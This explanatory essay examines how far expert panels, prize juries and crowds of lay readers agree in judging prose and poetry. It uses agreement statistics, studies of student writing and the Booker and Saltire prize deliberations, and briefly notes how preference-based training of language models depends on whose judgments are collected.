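# Do expert panels and crowds of readers disagree about good prose?

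## What is being compared, and how is agreement measured?

Publishers, prize juries and creative writing programmes rely on people with literary training to judge how good a piece of writing is, while sales figures, polls and review sites reflect the opinions of readers in general. Psychologists have studied aesthetic judgment for about a century, but they were late to study creative writing. When Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) compared ratings by published poets with ratings by students in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, they knew of only one earlier study that compared expert and novice ratings of creative writing. Computer scientists have since begun comparing expert and nonexpert judgments too, because companies train language models partly on people's opinions of what the models write.

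In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked judges which of two short passages about a character named Kant was better written. Both passages covered the same events. A trained writer wrote one and a language model wrote the other, and the judges did not know which was which. An expert preferred the second passage for its "idiosyncratic narrative voice" and for the internet slang that marked Kant as a millennial who spends a lot of time online. A reader without literary training had to read that passage twice, found it hard to follow, and chose the first for its simple language. On another pair of passages, an expert and a lay reader picked the same one, and both admired its imagery. Judgments from single readers cannot show how often expert panels and crowds disagree, by how much, or why, because those questions are about groups.

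Suppose ten editors and a hundred students score four stories from 1 to 6. The editors may disagree with each other, with one giving a story 2 and another giving it 5. This is disagreement within a group, and its size doesn't depend on the students' scores. Averaging each group's scores hides this disagreement but lets us compare the two groups. The table shows two invented outcomes of that comparison.

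| Average score | Story A | Story B | Story C | Story D | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editors | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Students with opposite tastes | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Students with the same tastes, but more generous | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.5 |

The students with opposite tastes have the same overall mean score as the editors but would give the prize to a different story. The generous students differ from the editors only in severity. They score every story a point higher, so they would choose the same winner.

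Differences in severity also appear in real data. In the study by Kaufman and colleagues, poets gave a set of very short science-fiction poems a mean of 3.09 out of 6, and students gave them 4.47. The researchers attributed the gap to the poets' higher standards, since poets normally read better poems than these, but added that higher standards could not explain why the two groups favoured different poems. The size of the gap is a little doubtful. The researchers asked judges to place a roughly even number of poems at each of the six levels, so any judge who complied would have a mean near 3.5. The published results also include a top student average of 6.88, which is above the scale's maximum of 6.

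### Who counts as an expert, and who makes up a crowd

An expert panel is a group of judges chosen for their training or standing in writing. Authors, editors, critics, prize judges and graduates of writing programmes all qualify, though they do different work. An editor has to ask whether a book will sell. A prize jury often argues its way to a decision, so its verdict is not an average of independent opinions. Sometimes the expertise is only partly literary. In 1998 the Modern Library, an imprint of Random House, had its board choose the hundred best English-language novels of the century. The 12 members, whom a public library's reading list, *Best 100* (2013), names, included the novelists A. S. Byatt and Salman Rushdie but also the historians Daniel Boorstin and Arthur Schlesinger Jr. (William Styron, another member, had a novel of his own at number 96.)

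In recent experiments with AI prose, "expert" usually means someone who has or is studying for a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the usual US graduate degree in creative writing. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from leading programmes, who wrote the human passages and judged passages by others. They argue that MFA writers can stand in for expert writers generally, because so many prominent novelists hold the degree. This is a reasonable way to find good writers, but weaker evidence that they judge prose as editors or critics would. The panel was also young, aged 25 to 35, and its members had similar training. Chakrabarty and Dhillon cite the critic Mark McGurl on how such programmes moved from teaching "show, don't tell" to teaching "find your voice". People who have learned to prize voice will tend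 to reward it, as the expert on the Kant passages did, so some of a panel's agreement may come from its training.

The expertise a judge needs depends on the texts. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, require only that judges be familiar with the kind of work, and note that both children and adults have rated paper collages reliably. Kaufman and colleagues suspected that teachers of creative writing might judge beginners' poems better than award-winning poets do. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, therefore place "quasi-experts" between novices and experts and treat them as a possible compromise for researchers who cannot assemble a full panel.

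A crowd is a larger group of readers not chosen for literary training. Its members have just as little in common. The students who rated poems for Kaufman and colleagues received course credit. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid 516 people through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. All had college degrees, came from the United States or Britain, and had a perfect record on earlier tasks. The researchers excluded anyone who spent under 30 seconds on a comparison or used AI to write the required explanation. So this crowd was more educated and more attentive than the general public.

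Users of the review site Goodreads differ from both groups because they rate books they chose to read, usually knowing the author's name and often the book's reputation. Voters on the discussion site Reddit can often see how others have voted. Another weakness of open polls is that anyone with a cause can join. When the Modern Library invited the public to vote on the web, it received 217,520 votes, and Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* finished first. The Modern Library's own board had chosen James Joyce's *Ulysses*. The Los Angeles Times article *Top 100 20th Century Novels?* reported suspicions that Rand "fanatics" had stuffed the ballot box. A finding about Prolific workers therefore does not carry over to Goodreads or an open poll without further evidence.

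### Ratings, rubrics and pairs

Much of the older evidence comes from the consensual assessment technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Its working definition is that a piece of work is creative to the extent that suitable judges agree it is. *The Gold Standard for Assessing Creativity* (Baer and McKool, 2014) describes the procedure. The researcher gives everyone the same task, such as writing a story about a boy and a girl in a drawing. Judges then score all the stories on a scale, often 1 to 5, without conferring or giving reasons. They receive no criteria or training. They must use the whole scale and compare the stories with one another, not with great literature. Hennessey and colleagues add that each judge should see the stories in a different random order. The researcher averages the scores and checks how consistent the judges were.

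Scores from this procedure are meaningful only within the pool of works being judged. A poem that scores 5 among beginners' poems might score 2 among published ones. Creativity is also narrower than good prose. Baer and McKool report that in Amabile's work with collages, ratings of creativity had almost no relation to ratings of technical goodness.

The method is also circular. If agreement among experts defines creativity, students who rate differently are wrong by definition. Baer and McKool accept this because, in their view, no measure of a work is more objective than the collective judgment of people in the field. Zedelius, Mills and Schooler (2018), in *Beyond subjective judgments*, are less comfortable with it, because the experts' standards stay unstated and others can check only how much the experts agree. They had judges score stories for imagery, voice and originality using a rubric,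 a set of written criteria. A rubric makes the standards explicit, and judges don't need to be experts to use it. But Zou and Xu, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), object that a rubric fixes the dimensions of quality in advance, while good creative work may have merits that nobody foresaw.

Studies of AI prose more often use pairwise comparison, in which a reader sees two texts and picks the better one. This removes the effect of severity, because harsh and lenient judges must both choose. It also discards the strength of the preference, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. The wording of the question still matters. Chakrabarty and colleagues told readers to consider coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and the lay reader who rejected the livelier Kant passage praised the other as "effective, fluent and coherent". Some of the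 lay preference for clarity may come from the instructions, although the experts were given the same ones.

### Kappa, correlation and alpha

Two judges who tossed coins would agree on about half of all pairs, so a raw agreement rate flatters them. Kappa corrects for this. It takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

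Say two judges choose between a human and an AI passage 100 times, agree 70 times, and each pick the human passage half the time. Chance alone would give 50 agreements, so kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.40. If each judge instead picks the human passage 80% of the time, chance alone would give 68 agreements, and 70 agreements give a kappa of only 0.06. Fleiss' kappa, which Chakrabarty and colleagues used, works for more than two judges.

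A group of readers can have a preference even when its kappa is low. If each reader chooses the AI passage 60% of the time, but readers agree with each other only as often as chance would predict, their kappa is zero and the group still leans towards AI prose.

Correlation is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relation, and −1 when one falls in exact proportion as the other rises. It doesn't depend on how severely each group scores, so in the table of editors and students, the editors' averages correlate at 1 with those of the generous students. They correlate at −1 with those of the students whose tastes are opposite. If two judges score three stories 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2, they agree on the worst story but swap the other two, and their correlation is 0.5.

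Coefficient alpha measures how reliable the combined score of a whole panel is. Judges who agree push the same stories up and the same stories down, so their summed scores spread widely, whereas judges who disagree cancel one another out. With k judges, the formula is:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the judges' separate variances / variance of the summed scores)

The two judges' scores of 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 each have a variance of 0.67, and their sums of 2, 5 and 5 have a variance of 2. Alpha is therefore 2 × (1 − 1.33 / 2), or 0.67. This is higher than the correlation of 0.5 between the judges because alpha measures the reliability of their combined score. Kaufman and colleagues call an alpha of 0.70 sufficient, 0.80 good and 0.90 excellent.

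Language researchers also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is different from coefficient alpha. Like kappa, it measures agreement between individual judges after allowing for chance. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists an alpha of 0.12 for crowd ratings of how funny 10,000 texts were, which is most likely Krippendorff's. It would be a mistake to compare it with a coefficient alpha of 0.80 and conclude that one group was nearly seven times as consistent.

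### How a hundred inconsistent judges can give a stable average

Alpha rises as judges join a panel, even if they are no better than the ones already there. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts by how much. If r is the reliability of a single judge, roughly the average correlation between any two, then the average of n judges has this reliability:

R = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

In an invented crowd, any two readers' scores correlate at only 0.10. The variance in scores is therefore one part shared opinion and nine parts private reaction. Averaging a hundred readers' scores leaves the shared part at 1 and divides the private part by a hundred, to 0.09. Shared opinion then makes up 1 / 1.09 of the variance in the average, a reliability of 0.92. The next table compares this crowd with an invented expert panel whose members' scores correlate at 0.40.

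| Number of judges | Reliability of the crowd's average | Reliability of the experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

A hundred of these readers produce a steadier average than ten of the experts. Comparing alphas without accounting for group size can therefore make a crowd look more consistent than a panel. This nearly happened with the students in Kaufman and colleagues' study, whose alpha fell from 0.935 to 0.575 when the researchers adjusted it to ten raters. Conversely, a small crowd's average can be unreliable because it has so few raters. In *CLIN* (2026), a study of short Persian literary texts, the average of five annotators had a reliability of 0.49 for creativity. By the formula, reaching 0.80 would take about 21 such annotators.

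The calculation assumes that judges err independently. Reddit voters who can see the running score do not, so a thousand of them may be equivalent to far fewer independent judges. The calculation also treats every private reaction as error. Some reactions do come from haste or boredom, but others reflect settled personal taste, which is why Chakrabarty and colleagues expected low agreement among general readers. Averaging also doesn't correct a bias that everyone shares. If all the readers slightly dislike long sentences, the average of a hundred ratings will reflect that dislike very precisely. Kaufman and colleagues make the same point about experts, who can agree closely and still apply the wrong standard.

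Random error also lowers the correlation between two groups, and so makes them look further apart than they are. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.35 between experts and crowd. If it used three judges from each of the invented groups, the reliabilities are 0.67 and 0.25, and the expected correlation would be only 0.41 even if the groups had identical underlying tastes. Correcting for this raises the 0.35 to 0.86, which is close agreement. If the study used ten experts and a hundred readers, the same 0.35 corrects to just 0.39, and the groups' tastes do differ. The corrected figure is an estimate and can exceed 1 when the reliabilities are uncertain. It also describes ideal groups free of error, so it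 doesn't show how well three actual readers could replace three actual editors.

### Preference-based training

In preference-based training, developers adjust a language model to produce outputs that people prefer. Typically they show judges two responses to the same request, record which one each judge picks, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The language model is then trained to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's only standard of good prose comes from the choices in its training data. If those choices come mostly from readers like the one who wanted Kant's story in simple language, the training will favour simple language, and if they come from the expert's colleagues, it will favour a distinctive voice.

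## How far do experts agree with one another?

Researchers have found some of the closest agreement among experts on the writing of American schoolchildren. In *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004) gave 13 experts 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by eighth-graders, who are about 13 years old. The pieces came from a 1998 national study in which students put together folders of their best classroom work. In most earlier studies, everyone had written to the same prompt. The researchers wanted to know whether experts would still agree when the assignments differed, since a single class might have worked from as many as 30.

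Five of the judges were writers or editors of literary journals, four taught creative writing, and four were psychologists who study creativity. All had read work by students of this age before. Each judge scored every piece for creativity on a six-point scale, by post, without talking to the others. Coefficient alpha was 0.957 for the narratives, 0.940 for the stories and 0.868 for the poems. These values are higher than those in almost all earlier studies that used the technique. The researchers attributed this mainly to the range of the writing, since the students came from schools of every kind, and thought that having 13 judges probably helped.

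As a more cautious test, they drew three random pairs of judges for each kind of writing and correlated their scores. The correlations averaged 0.79 for narratives, 0.76 for stories and 0.66 for poems. These figures are hard to square with the alphas. The Spearman-Brown formula also works backwards, from the reliability R of n judges to the average correlation r between two:

r = R / (n − (n − 1) × R)

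For the poems this gives 0.868 / (13 − 12 × 0.868), or about 0.34, roughly half the correlation found in the three pairs. It gives 0.55 for the stories and 0.63 for the narratives. Thirteen judges form 78 possible pairs, so the three that the researchers drew may have agreed unusually well, although all three pairs of poetry judges correlated above 0.60, which would be unlikely if the typical correlation were 0.34. The lower figures are safer because they use every judge's scores.

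### A famous case of disagreement

People who doubt that anyone can grade writing reliably often cite *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), in which 53 distinguished readers graded 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-point scale. Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received at least seven. The median correlation between pairs of readers was 0.31. More than half the variation in grades came from random error or readers' individual preferences.

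Only part of this panel was expert, since it included natural scientists, social scientists, lawyers and business executives as well as English teachers, writers and editors. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to see what people disagreed about. The spread of grades also exaggerates the disagreement, because one unusually harsh grader and one unusually generous one among the 53 readers are enough to stretch a paper's grades across most of the scale. The correlation of 0.31 is the better measure, and it is close to the 0.34 for the poems.

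| Texts | Correlation between two judges | Reliability of 5 judges' average | Reliability of 13 judges' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narratives (Baer and colleagues) | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Stories (Baer and colleagues) | 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Poems (Baer and colleagues) | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| Freshman papers (Diederich and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

Thirteen of the 1961 readers would therefore have produced an average almost as reliable as the one that Baer and colleagues reported for poems. The 1961 study is known for showing that experts disagree and Baer's for showing that they agree, but much of the contrast arises because Baer and colleagues reported the reliability of a whole panel, while the 1961 study reported the correlation between two readers. For narratives and stories, though, pairs of Baer's judges did agree more than pairs of the 1961 readers.

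Diederich and colleagues also found a "substantial core" of agreement about the papers' merit. They used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together, and identified five "schools of thought" that accounted for most of the systematic differences. Readers in each of the other professions, such as lawyers, agreed slightly more with the English teachers than with members of their own profession. We would expect this if the English teachers were closest to a standard that the other professions shared but applied less consistently.

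An earlier study from the same organisation, Educational Testing Service, had a similar result with a narrower panel. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, analysed the grades that 20 readers gave to 38 essays. All the readers' grades shared one large factor, which indicates considerable agreement. Three weak factors suggested different schools of thought, but the researchers warned that these might be chance groupings.

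### Why agreement depends on the texts

The correlation between two judges is roughly the fraction of the variance in their scores that they share, so it depends on how much the texts differ in quality. If editors score manuscripts that range from dreadful to excellent, with a shared variance of 1.5 and a private variance of 1 for each editor, their scores correlate at 1.5 / 2.5, or 0.60. If they then score only the best manuscripts, whose quality is spread half as widely, the shared variance falls to a quarter of its earlier value, or 0.375, while the private variance stays at 1. The correlation falls to 0.27, although the editors have not changed their standards.

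*Art or Artifice?* (2023) gives a good example of this effect in real data. Ten experts (creative writing teachers, literary agents and writers with an MFA) read 48 stories in groups of four. Each group had one story from *The New Yorker* and three that language models of the time had written from a one-sentence summary of its plot. The experts did not know this. They answered 14 yes-or-no questions on each story, about things such as pacing, originality and character development. Three experts judged each story, and Fleiss' kappa averaged 0.41. It was lowest, at 0.27, for coherence and for the balance of scene and exposition, and highest, at 0.66, for originality of theme and for whether the story had a subtext.

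This agreement seems to have come from the experts' shared view that *The New Yorker*'s stories were better than the models'. Except on originality of theme, they showed little agreement about which of the magazine's 12 stories were better than the others. On the question about subtext, they passed the magazine's stories 89% of the time and the three models' stories 3%, 11% and 6% of the time. If judges shared these pass rates but agreed on nothing else, so that every *New Yorker* story had the same 89% chance of passing, their kappa would be about 0.65, nearly the same as the experts' 0.66. The same calculation for all 14 questions gives an average of about 0.40, against the 0.41 that the study reports. For originality of theme, it gives 0.43, and the experts' kappa was well above that.

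This one study also heavily influences a recent survey of the field, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*. Spangher and colleagues searched for published measurements of human agreement on hundreds of criteria for judging texts, including fiction, humour, news and academic papers. In the two larger of their three groups of criteria, they found measurements for 679 criteria and classed agreement as low (below 0.40) on 357 of them, or 53%. But 131 of those 357 rest on the expert judgments of the same 48 stories, as the researchers point out. Many of the other measurements match their criteria only loosely, because the original studies measured agreement about a whole joke or manuscript rather than the particular criterion.

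Experts can agree on which of two passages is better even when human and AI prose are fairly evenly matched overall. Chakrabarty and colleagues asked their MFA panel which was better written, a human passage or an AI one. Kappa was 0.41 when the AI passage came from in-context prompting, where the model receives instructions and examples but no further training. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers had fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on the complete works of the author it was imitating. With fine-tuning, the experts chose the AI passage 58% of the time. Two judges with that leaning would agree on 51% of pairs by chance, and a kappa of 0.67 means that they agreed on about 84%. The experts therefore saw a clear winner in most pairs, sometimes the human passage and sometimes the AI one.

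Experts don't always disagree more about good writing than about bad. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), literary experts rated very short stories in Spanish. They agreed most about two stories by an experienced author, whose work they rated above a beginner's. Two stories are not much evidence, but they are a reason to be careful about claiming that experts agree only on what is bad.

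A narrow range of quality also can't explain the low correlation in the 1961 study, because the freshmen varied widely in ability. The judges' mix of professions and lack of common instructions probably mattered. For the eighth-graders, the same judges rated all three kinds of writing using the same procedure, but they agreed much less about the poems than about the narratives. Perhaps the poems differed less in quality, or perhaps experts have more varied tastes in poetry, but we can't tell which from the alphas.

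### Editors and other professional readers

Agreement among book editors is hard to measure because an editor who turns down a novel usually doesn't know how other editors would have scored it. Screenplays are a closer parallel than student essays. On the Black List website, screenwriters pay professional readers to evaluate their scripts. Its founder, Franklin Leonard, published an analysis of the readers' consistency in 2026. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* lists intraclass correlations of 0.29 to 0.37 from that analysis. An intraclass correlation is another measure of agreement between judges, and 1 again means perfect agreement.

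The same survey lists a review of 48 studies of academic peer review, in which the average intraclass correlation was 0.34 and the average kappa was 0.17. Peer reviewers mostly judge whether research is sound and important, so this is weaker evidence about taste in prose. Still, it shows that low agreement among professionals also occurs outside literature.

If two readers' scores correlate at 0.33, the average of two readers' scores has a reliability of only 0.50, and it takes about eight readers to reach 0.80. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that a manuscript is bad, while eight are much stronger evidence, provided the readers judged independently and considered quality rather than likely sales.

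### How prize juries reach a decision

Unlike research panels, prize juries must produce a winner. The novelist Rebecca Makkai, in an essay quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, says that judges usually communicate with one another and often define their own criteria along the way. One criterion might be which book affected them most. Makkai also asks who on a jury can sway the others, which would not be an issue on a panel whose members score alone.

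Most accounts of juries come from journalists or from judges' recollections. Marsden and Squires (2019), in *The First Rule of Judging Club…*, had better access. Claire Squires judged the Saltire Society's literary awards, a group of Scottish book prizes, from 2011 to 2014. Stevie Marsden helped to run the awards while researching a doctorate about them, and kept notes and transcripts of the meetings. Their article describes only one organisation, and Squires was a participant with her own views about how it should work, but outsiders rarely see a jury in this much detail.

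In Squires's second year, the judges discussed a longlist and then scored the last eight or nine books in secret. They added up the scores, dropped the lowest-scoring books to make a shortlist, and gave the prize to the book with the highest total. The book Squires had ranked first did not reach the shortlist. She complained that this system favoured books that everyone found fairly good over a book that one judge loved and others disliked.

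An invented jury of five shows how this happens. The judges score three novels out of 10.

| Novel | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Judge 4 | Judge 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 31 |
| Y | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 33 |

If each judge votes for a favourite, X wins by three votes to two. If the jury adds up the scores, Y wins, although it is nobody's favourite. If judges can veto a book they can't stand, judges 4 and 5 will block X, and Y then beats Z by three votes to two. When scores are added up, judge 5 could also cheat by pretending to dislike Y and scoring it 1. Y's total would then fall to 29, and judge 5's favourite, Z, would win.

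Whether Y is a bad winner depends on whether judges 4 and 5 scored X so low by mistake or out of settled taste. If it was taste, Y won on the total only because it offended the judges least.

Squires showed her colleagues something similar with a spreadsheet of partly real scores from six judges for nine books. One judge's favourite missed the shortlist. Disregarding all scores of four or below replaced one of the six shortlisted books and produced a tie for first place. The panel later stopped choosing the winner by score and held a separate meeting to choose it. At one such meeting, in 2014, three books were left and the chair suggested a secret ballot. Squires objected that a judge could vote strategically. Another judge had a favourite but "wouldn't storm out in a rage" if any of the three won. Everyone then named a favourite openly and settled on a winner without a ballot.

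Even with discussion, Squires thought that highly acclaimed authors got onto the longlist almost automatically. Judges had also been reading between 70 and more than 100 books a year, so in 2013 the society began dividing the books among pairs or small groups of judges, with each group choosing three or four for the whole panel to read. The administrators mistakenly sent one book to two pairs. Squires and her partner would have rejected it, but the other pair liked it and put it through. This was only one book, but when a book went to a single pair, nobody could know whether another pair would have decided differently.

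### Compromise at the Booker Prize

The Booker Prize, the best-known British award for a novel, has all its judges read every submission. The historian Maya Jasanoff, who chaired the 2021 jury, said in Harvard Gazette's *How to pick a literary winner* (2021) that the judges disagreed more often than she had expected. Every book on the longlist had passionate supporters, but each of the five judges would have left out at least one. At monthly meetings, each judge named the three books they most admired and a few others worth discussing. To choose the longlist and shortlist, they sent rankings to the prize's director, who compiled them to help frame the discussion. Jasanoff said that other judges' praise changed how she saw books she had not liked, and that their criticisms helped her understand the faults of books she had.

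Discussion can produce real agreement as well as compromise, because a judge who has missed something in a book can go back and look for it. But we can't tell from the final verdict whether the judges persuaded one another or gave way.

Higgins (2021), in *Inside the Booker Prize*, reports that particularly divisive books are unlikely to win. Some of the 2020 judges, for example, thought Adam Mars-Jones's *Box Hill* unsuitable for recommending to friends and family. The novel is about a submissive and possibly abusive gay relationship and has an explicit sex scene near the start. The critic Finn McRedmond (2023) goes further in *The Booker Prize is becoming irrelevant*, arguing that winners are often the book "that no one would veto". This is a critic's opinion, not an account of the judges' deliberations, and it fits some years better than others. In 2019 the jury split the prize between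 Bernardine Evaristo and Margaret Atwood instead of settling on a compromise. Judges can also block a book without a formal veto. On a jury of five, a book with two firm opponents needs all three remaining votes.

The judging procedure affects which kinds of books can win. By the final meeting, judges have read the shortlisted books at least three times. Stuart Kelly, a judge in 2013, told Higgins that this is why comedy and crime never win, since no joke is still funny on the third reading. Most people who buy a novel read it once, so the judges are partly testing how well a book holds up on rereading, which matters less to other readers.

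Publishers also shape the result before the jury meets. Each imprint may submit only one novel, though judges can call in others. Some publishers study the judges' careers and choose a book they think the judges will like. In *Publishers, authors, and texts*, Childress, Rawlings and Moeran (2017) analysed all 1,094 novels submitted over nine years, considering the authors' characteristics, the publishers' status and features of the texts. Publishers' nominations reflected competition among groups from different parts of the former British Empire. In choosing shortlists, juries moved away from voices centred on England. In choosing winners, they increasingly favoured books with the approval of the literary establishment, and male voices over female ones. These patterns don't prove that any judge consciously preferred a novel because a man wrote it.

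### Does bargaining mean that there is no shared standard?

The bargaining in these accounts happens at the end of the judging. In 2021 the Booker judges read 158 books and had set aside all but about 30 before they began to choose a longlist of 13. They argued hardest over books that had already survived several rounds of elimination. Even judges with very similar standards would often disagree at that point, for the same reason that the correlation between the invented editors fell from 0.60 to 0.27. The accounts are therefore weak evidence that literary experts have no common standard, or that a prize goes to whichever book has the most persuasive advocate.

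The choice of judges adds to the disagreement. Gaby Wood, the prize's director, likes to put unlikely people together, such as the classicist Emily Wilson and the thriller writer Lee Child in 2020, and the founders wanted one judge to be an outsider. A jury picked for variety will disagree more than a typical group of editors or novelists, so it is a poor guide to how much experts in general differ. Still, Jasanoff says the 2021 judges converged on similar virtues, including vivid characters or settings, a fresh story, good sentences and interesting ideas. But they had been talking for months by then, and people who all value fresh stories can still differ about which stories are fresh.

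Better evidence for a shared standard comes from judges who could not influence one another. The 13 experts who scored eighth-graders' work by post shared a standard, and the 53 readers of freshman papers did too, to a lesser degree. Neither study used published novels, so the studies show that experts can tell weak writing from strong, but not how well experts can rank a shortlist.

The Booker data also count against the idea that bargaining is arbitrary. The prize has a new jury every year. If the result depended only on who happened to argue best, nine years of winners should show no consistent leanings, but Childress and colleagues found several. What the juries had in common may not have been a standard of prose, though. It may have been respect for reputation, or a bias towards men. The Saltire awards raise the same suspicion. By 2015 women had written or edited about 32% of the books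 submitted for its Book of the Year and First Book awards, according to Marsden and Squires, and yet only 14% of Book of the Year winners were women. (Women won half of the First Book awards.)

The sceptics have a stronger case about individual winners. Chigozie Obioma, one of the 2021 Booker judges, told Higgins that he had three or four winners in mind and that the outcome was "just luck". A rough calculation partly supports him. Suppose judges of novels agree as much as the readers of 1961 did, with a correlation of 0.31 between any two, and two juries of five score the same books without discussion. Across a wide field of submissions, the juries' average scores would correlate at about 0.69, so both would discard many of the same books. Among finalists whose quality is spread half as widely, the correlation would drop to about 0.36, and the juries would often choose different winners.

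## How far apart are experts and untrained readers on the same texts?

At two American universities, 205 students each wrote a poem and a short story online for extra credit, spending about ten minutes on each. The poem was a "SciFaiku", which has three lines, fewer than 17 syllables and a science-fiction theme. The story had to be titled either "2305" or "Execution". Experts and other students, each working alone, then scored the poems and stories for creativity.

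Kaufman and colleagues had ten published poets rate the poems in their 2008 study. Kaufman, Baer and Cole recruited ten published writers to rate the stories in *Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (2009). Five of the writers had an MFA and three had a doctorate in English. The crowd in each study was 106 students at California State University, San Bernardino. The two crowds had the same average age and the same number of men and women, so they were almost certainly the same people. Because the texts also came from the same amateurs, the two studies are unusually easy to compare.

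| | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between experts' and students' averages | 0.216 | 0.709 |
| Alpha of the 10 experts | 0.832 | 0.924 |
| Alpha of the 106 students | 0.935 | 0.925 |
| Alpha adjusted to 10 students | 0.575 | 0.533 |
| Correlation between two experts | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| Correlation between two students | 0.12 | 0.10 |

The correlations between two judges were calculated by applying the Spearman-Brown formula in reverse, while the other figures were reported by the researchers. They also reported an alpha of 0.804 for the poets after adjusting it to ten judges. There were already ten poets, so the adjustment should have changed nothing, and the researchers don't explain the drop.

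To see what these correlations mean in practice, pick two texts at random and ask whether the experts' and students' averages put them in the same order. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the chance is:

chance of the same order = 1/2 + arcsin(correlation) / π

For the poems this comes to 57%, which is barely better than tossing a coin. For the stories it is 75%.

Random error explains very little of the gap over poems. Correcting for attenuation raises the correlation only from 0.216 to 0.24 (0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935)), or to 0.25 with the lower alpha of 0.804 for the poets. If the poets and students had shared the same standard, we would expect an observed correlation of about 0.88. The same correction raises the correlation for stories from 0.71 to 0.77, so the experts and students also differed over fiction, but much less.

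The particular poems the students happened to write don't explain the gap either. With about 200 texts in each study, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is roughly 0.08 to 0.34 for poems and 0.63 to 0.77 for stories.

The students agreed with each other slightly more about the poems than about the stories, though not much about either, so they weren't simply guessing about the poems. Their shared opinion of the stories had a lot in common with the writers' opinion, but their shared opinion of the poems had little in common with the poets'.

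### Were the poets really harsher?

Experts and students gave the stories similar mean scores, 4.50 and 4.79. Their means for the poems were 3.09 and 4.47, but that gap is suspect because one poem's student average was 6.88, above the maximum score of 6.

*Furious Activity vs. Understanding* (Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, 2013), a later paper by some of the same researchers, may explain this. It returns to the story ratings and gives their scale as 1 to 10. The students may have used the same scale for the poems. If so, they were no more generous than the poets, because the students' mean of 4.47 was 39% of the way up their scale and the poets' mean of 3.09 was 42% of the way up theirs.

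This is a guess, because the published instructions for the poems specify a scale of 1 to 6. The researchers may instead have filled in missing ratings with statistical estimates, which could in principle exceed 6. But they kept only poems that at least three-quarters of the students had rated. Even if every real rating of the top poem was a 6, the estimates for its missing ratings would have had to average about 9.5. The difference in severity is therefore doubtful, but the difference in taste doesn't depend on it, because converting all the students' scores from one scale to another wouldn't change the correlation of 0.216.

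### Why poems divided the groups more than stories

The researchers attribute this to familiarity. Most students read some fiction and very little poetry, so they have had more practice at telling good stories from bad ones. This is plausible, but research on films doesn't fit it well. Students presumably know films at least as well as short stories, yet when 129 college students rated 680 films in research described by Kaufman and Baer, their ratings correlated at only 0.43 with those of professional critics. Ratings by IMDb users, many of them film enthusiasts, correlated with the critics' at 0.72.

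Another possible reason is the choice of experts. All ten judges of the stories had experience reading student writing, while the poets qualified by their publications. A poet who mostly reads published collections may notice things in a ten-minute SciFaiku that neither its author nor a student reader would think about. We can't separate the effect of the choice of experts from the effect of the form, because a different panel judged each kind of text.

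The SciFaikus were also only three lines long, but the poets evidently still agreed about them to some extent. Two poets' scores correlated at 0.33, almost the same as the 0.34 for the 13 experts who judged 102 eighth-grade poems in the 2004 study by Baer and colleagues.

In research by Teresa Amabile, poets agreed closely with five well-educated people who were not poets. Both groups rated a set of cinquains, a simple five-line form, and their scores correlated at 0.80. Kaufman and Baer find this hard to interpret, because poets rarely write cinquains and Amabile said little about the other judges' backgrounds. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 0.22 as the correlation between experts and nonexperts for poetry in general.

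### Readers with some training

If expertise causes the gap, people with a little of it should fall in between. The 2013 paper tested this by giving the same stories to 41 quasi-experts, who were trainee teachers, English teachers, or students who did research on creativity.

| Judges of the stories | Number | Correlation with the 10 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Students researching creativity | 12 | 0.91 |
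| English teachers | 9 | 0.86 |
| Future elementary school teachers | 10 | 0.80 |
| Future English teachers | 10 | 0.77 |
| All quasi-experts | 41 | 0.89 |
| All ordinary students | 106 | 0.72 |
| Ordinary students in random groups of ten | 10 | 0.56 on average |

The future English teachers' 0.77 can't be compared fairly with the ordinary students' 0.72, because there were only ten future teachers. When Kaufman and colleagues drew ten ordinary students at random 100 times, the correlation with the experts averaged 0.56 and ranged from 0.22 to 0.76. Researchers who recruited only ten untrained readers could therefore conclude that the public and the experts barely agree, or that they largely agree, depending on which ten they recruited.

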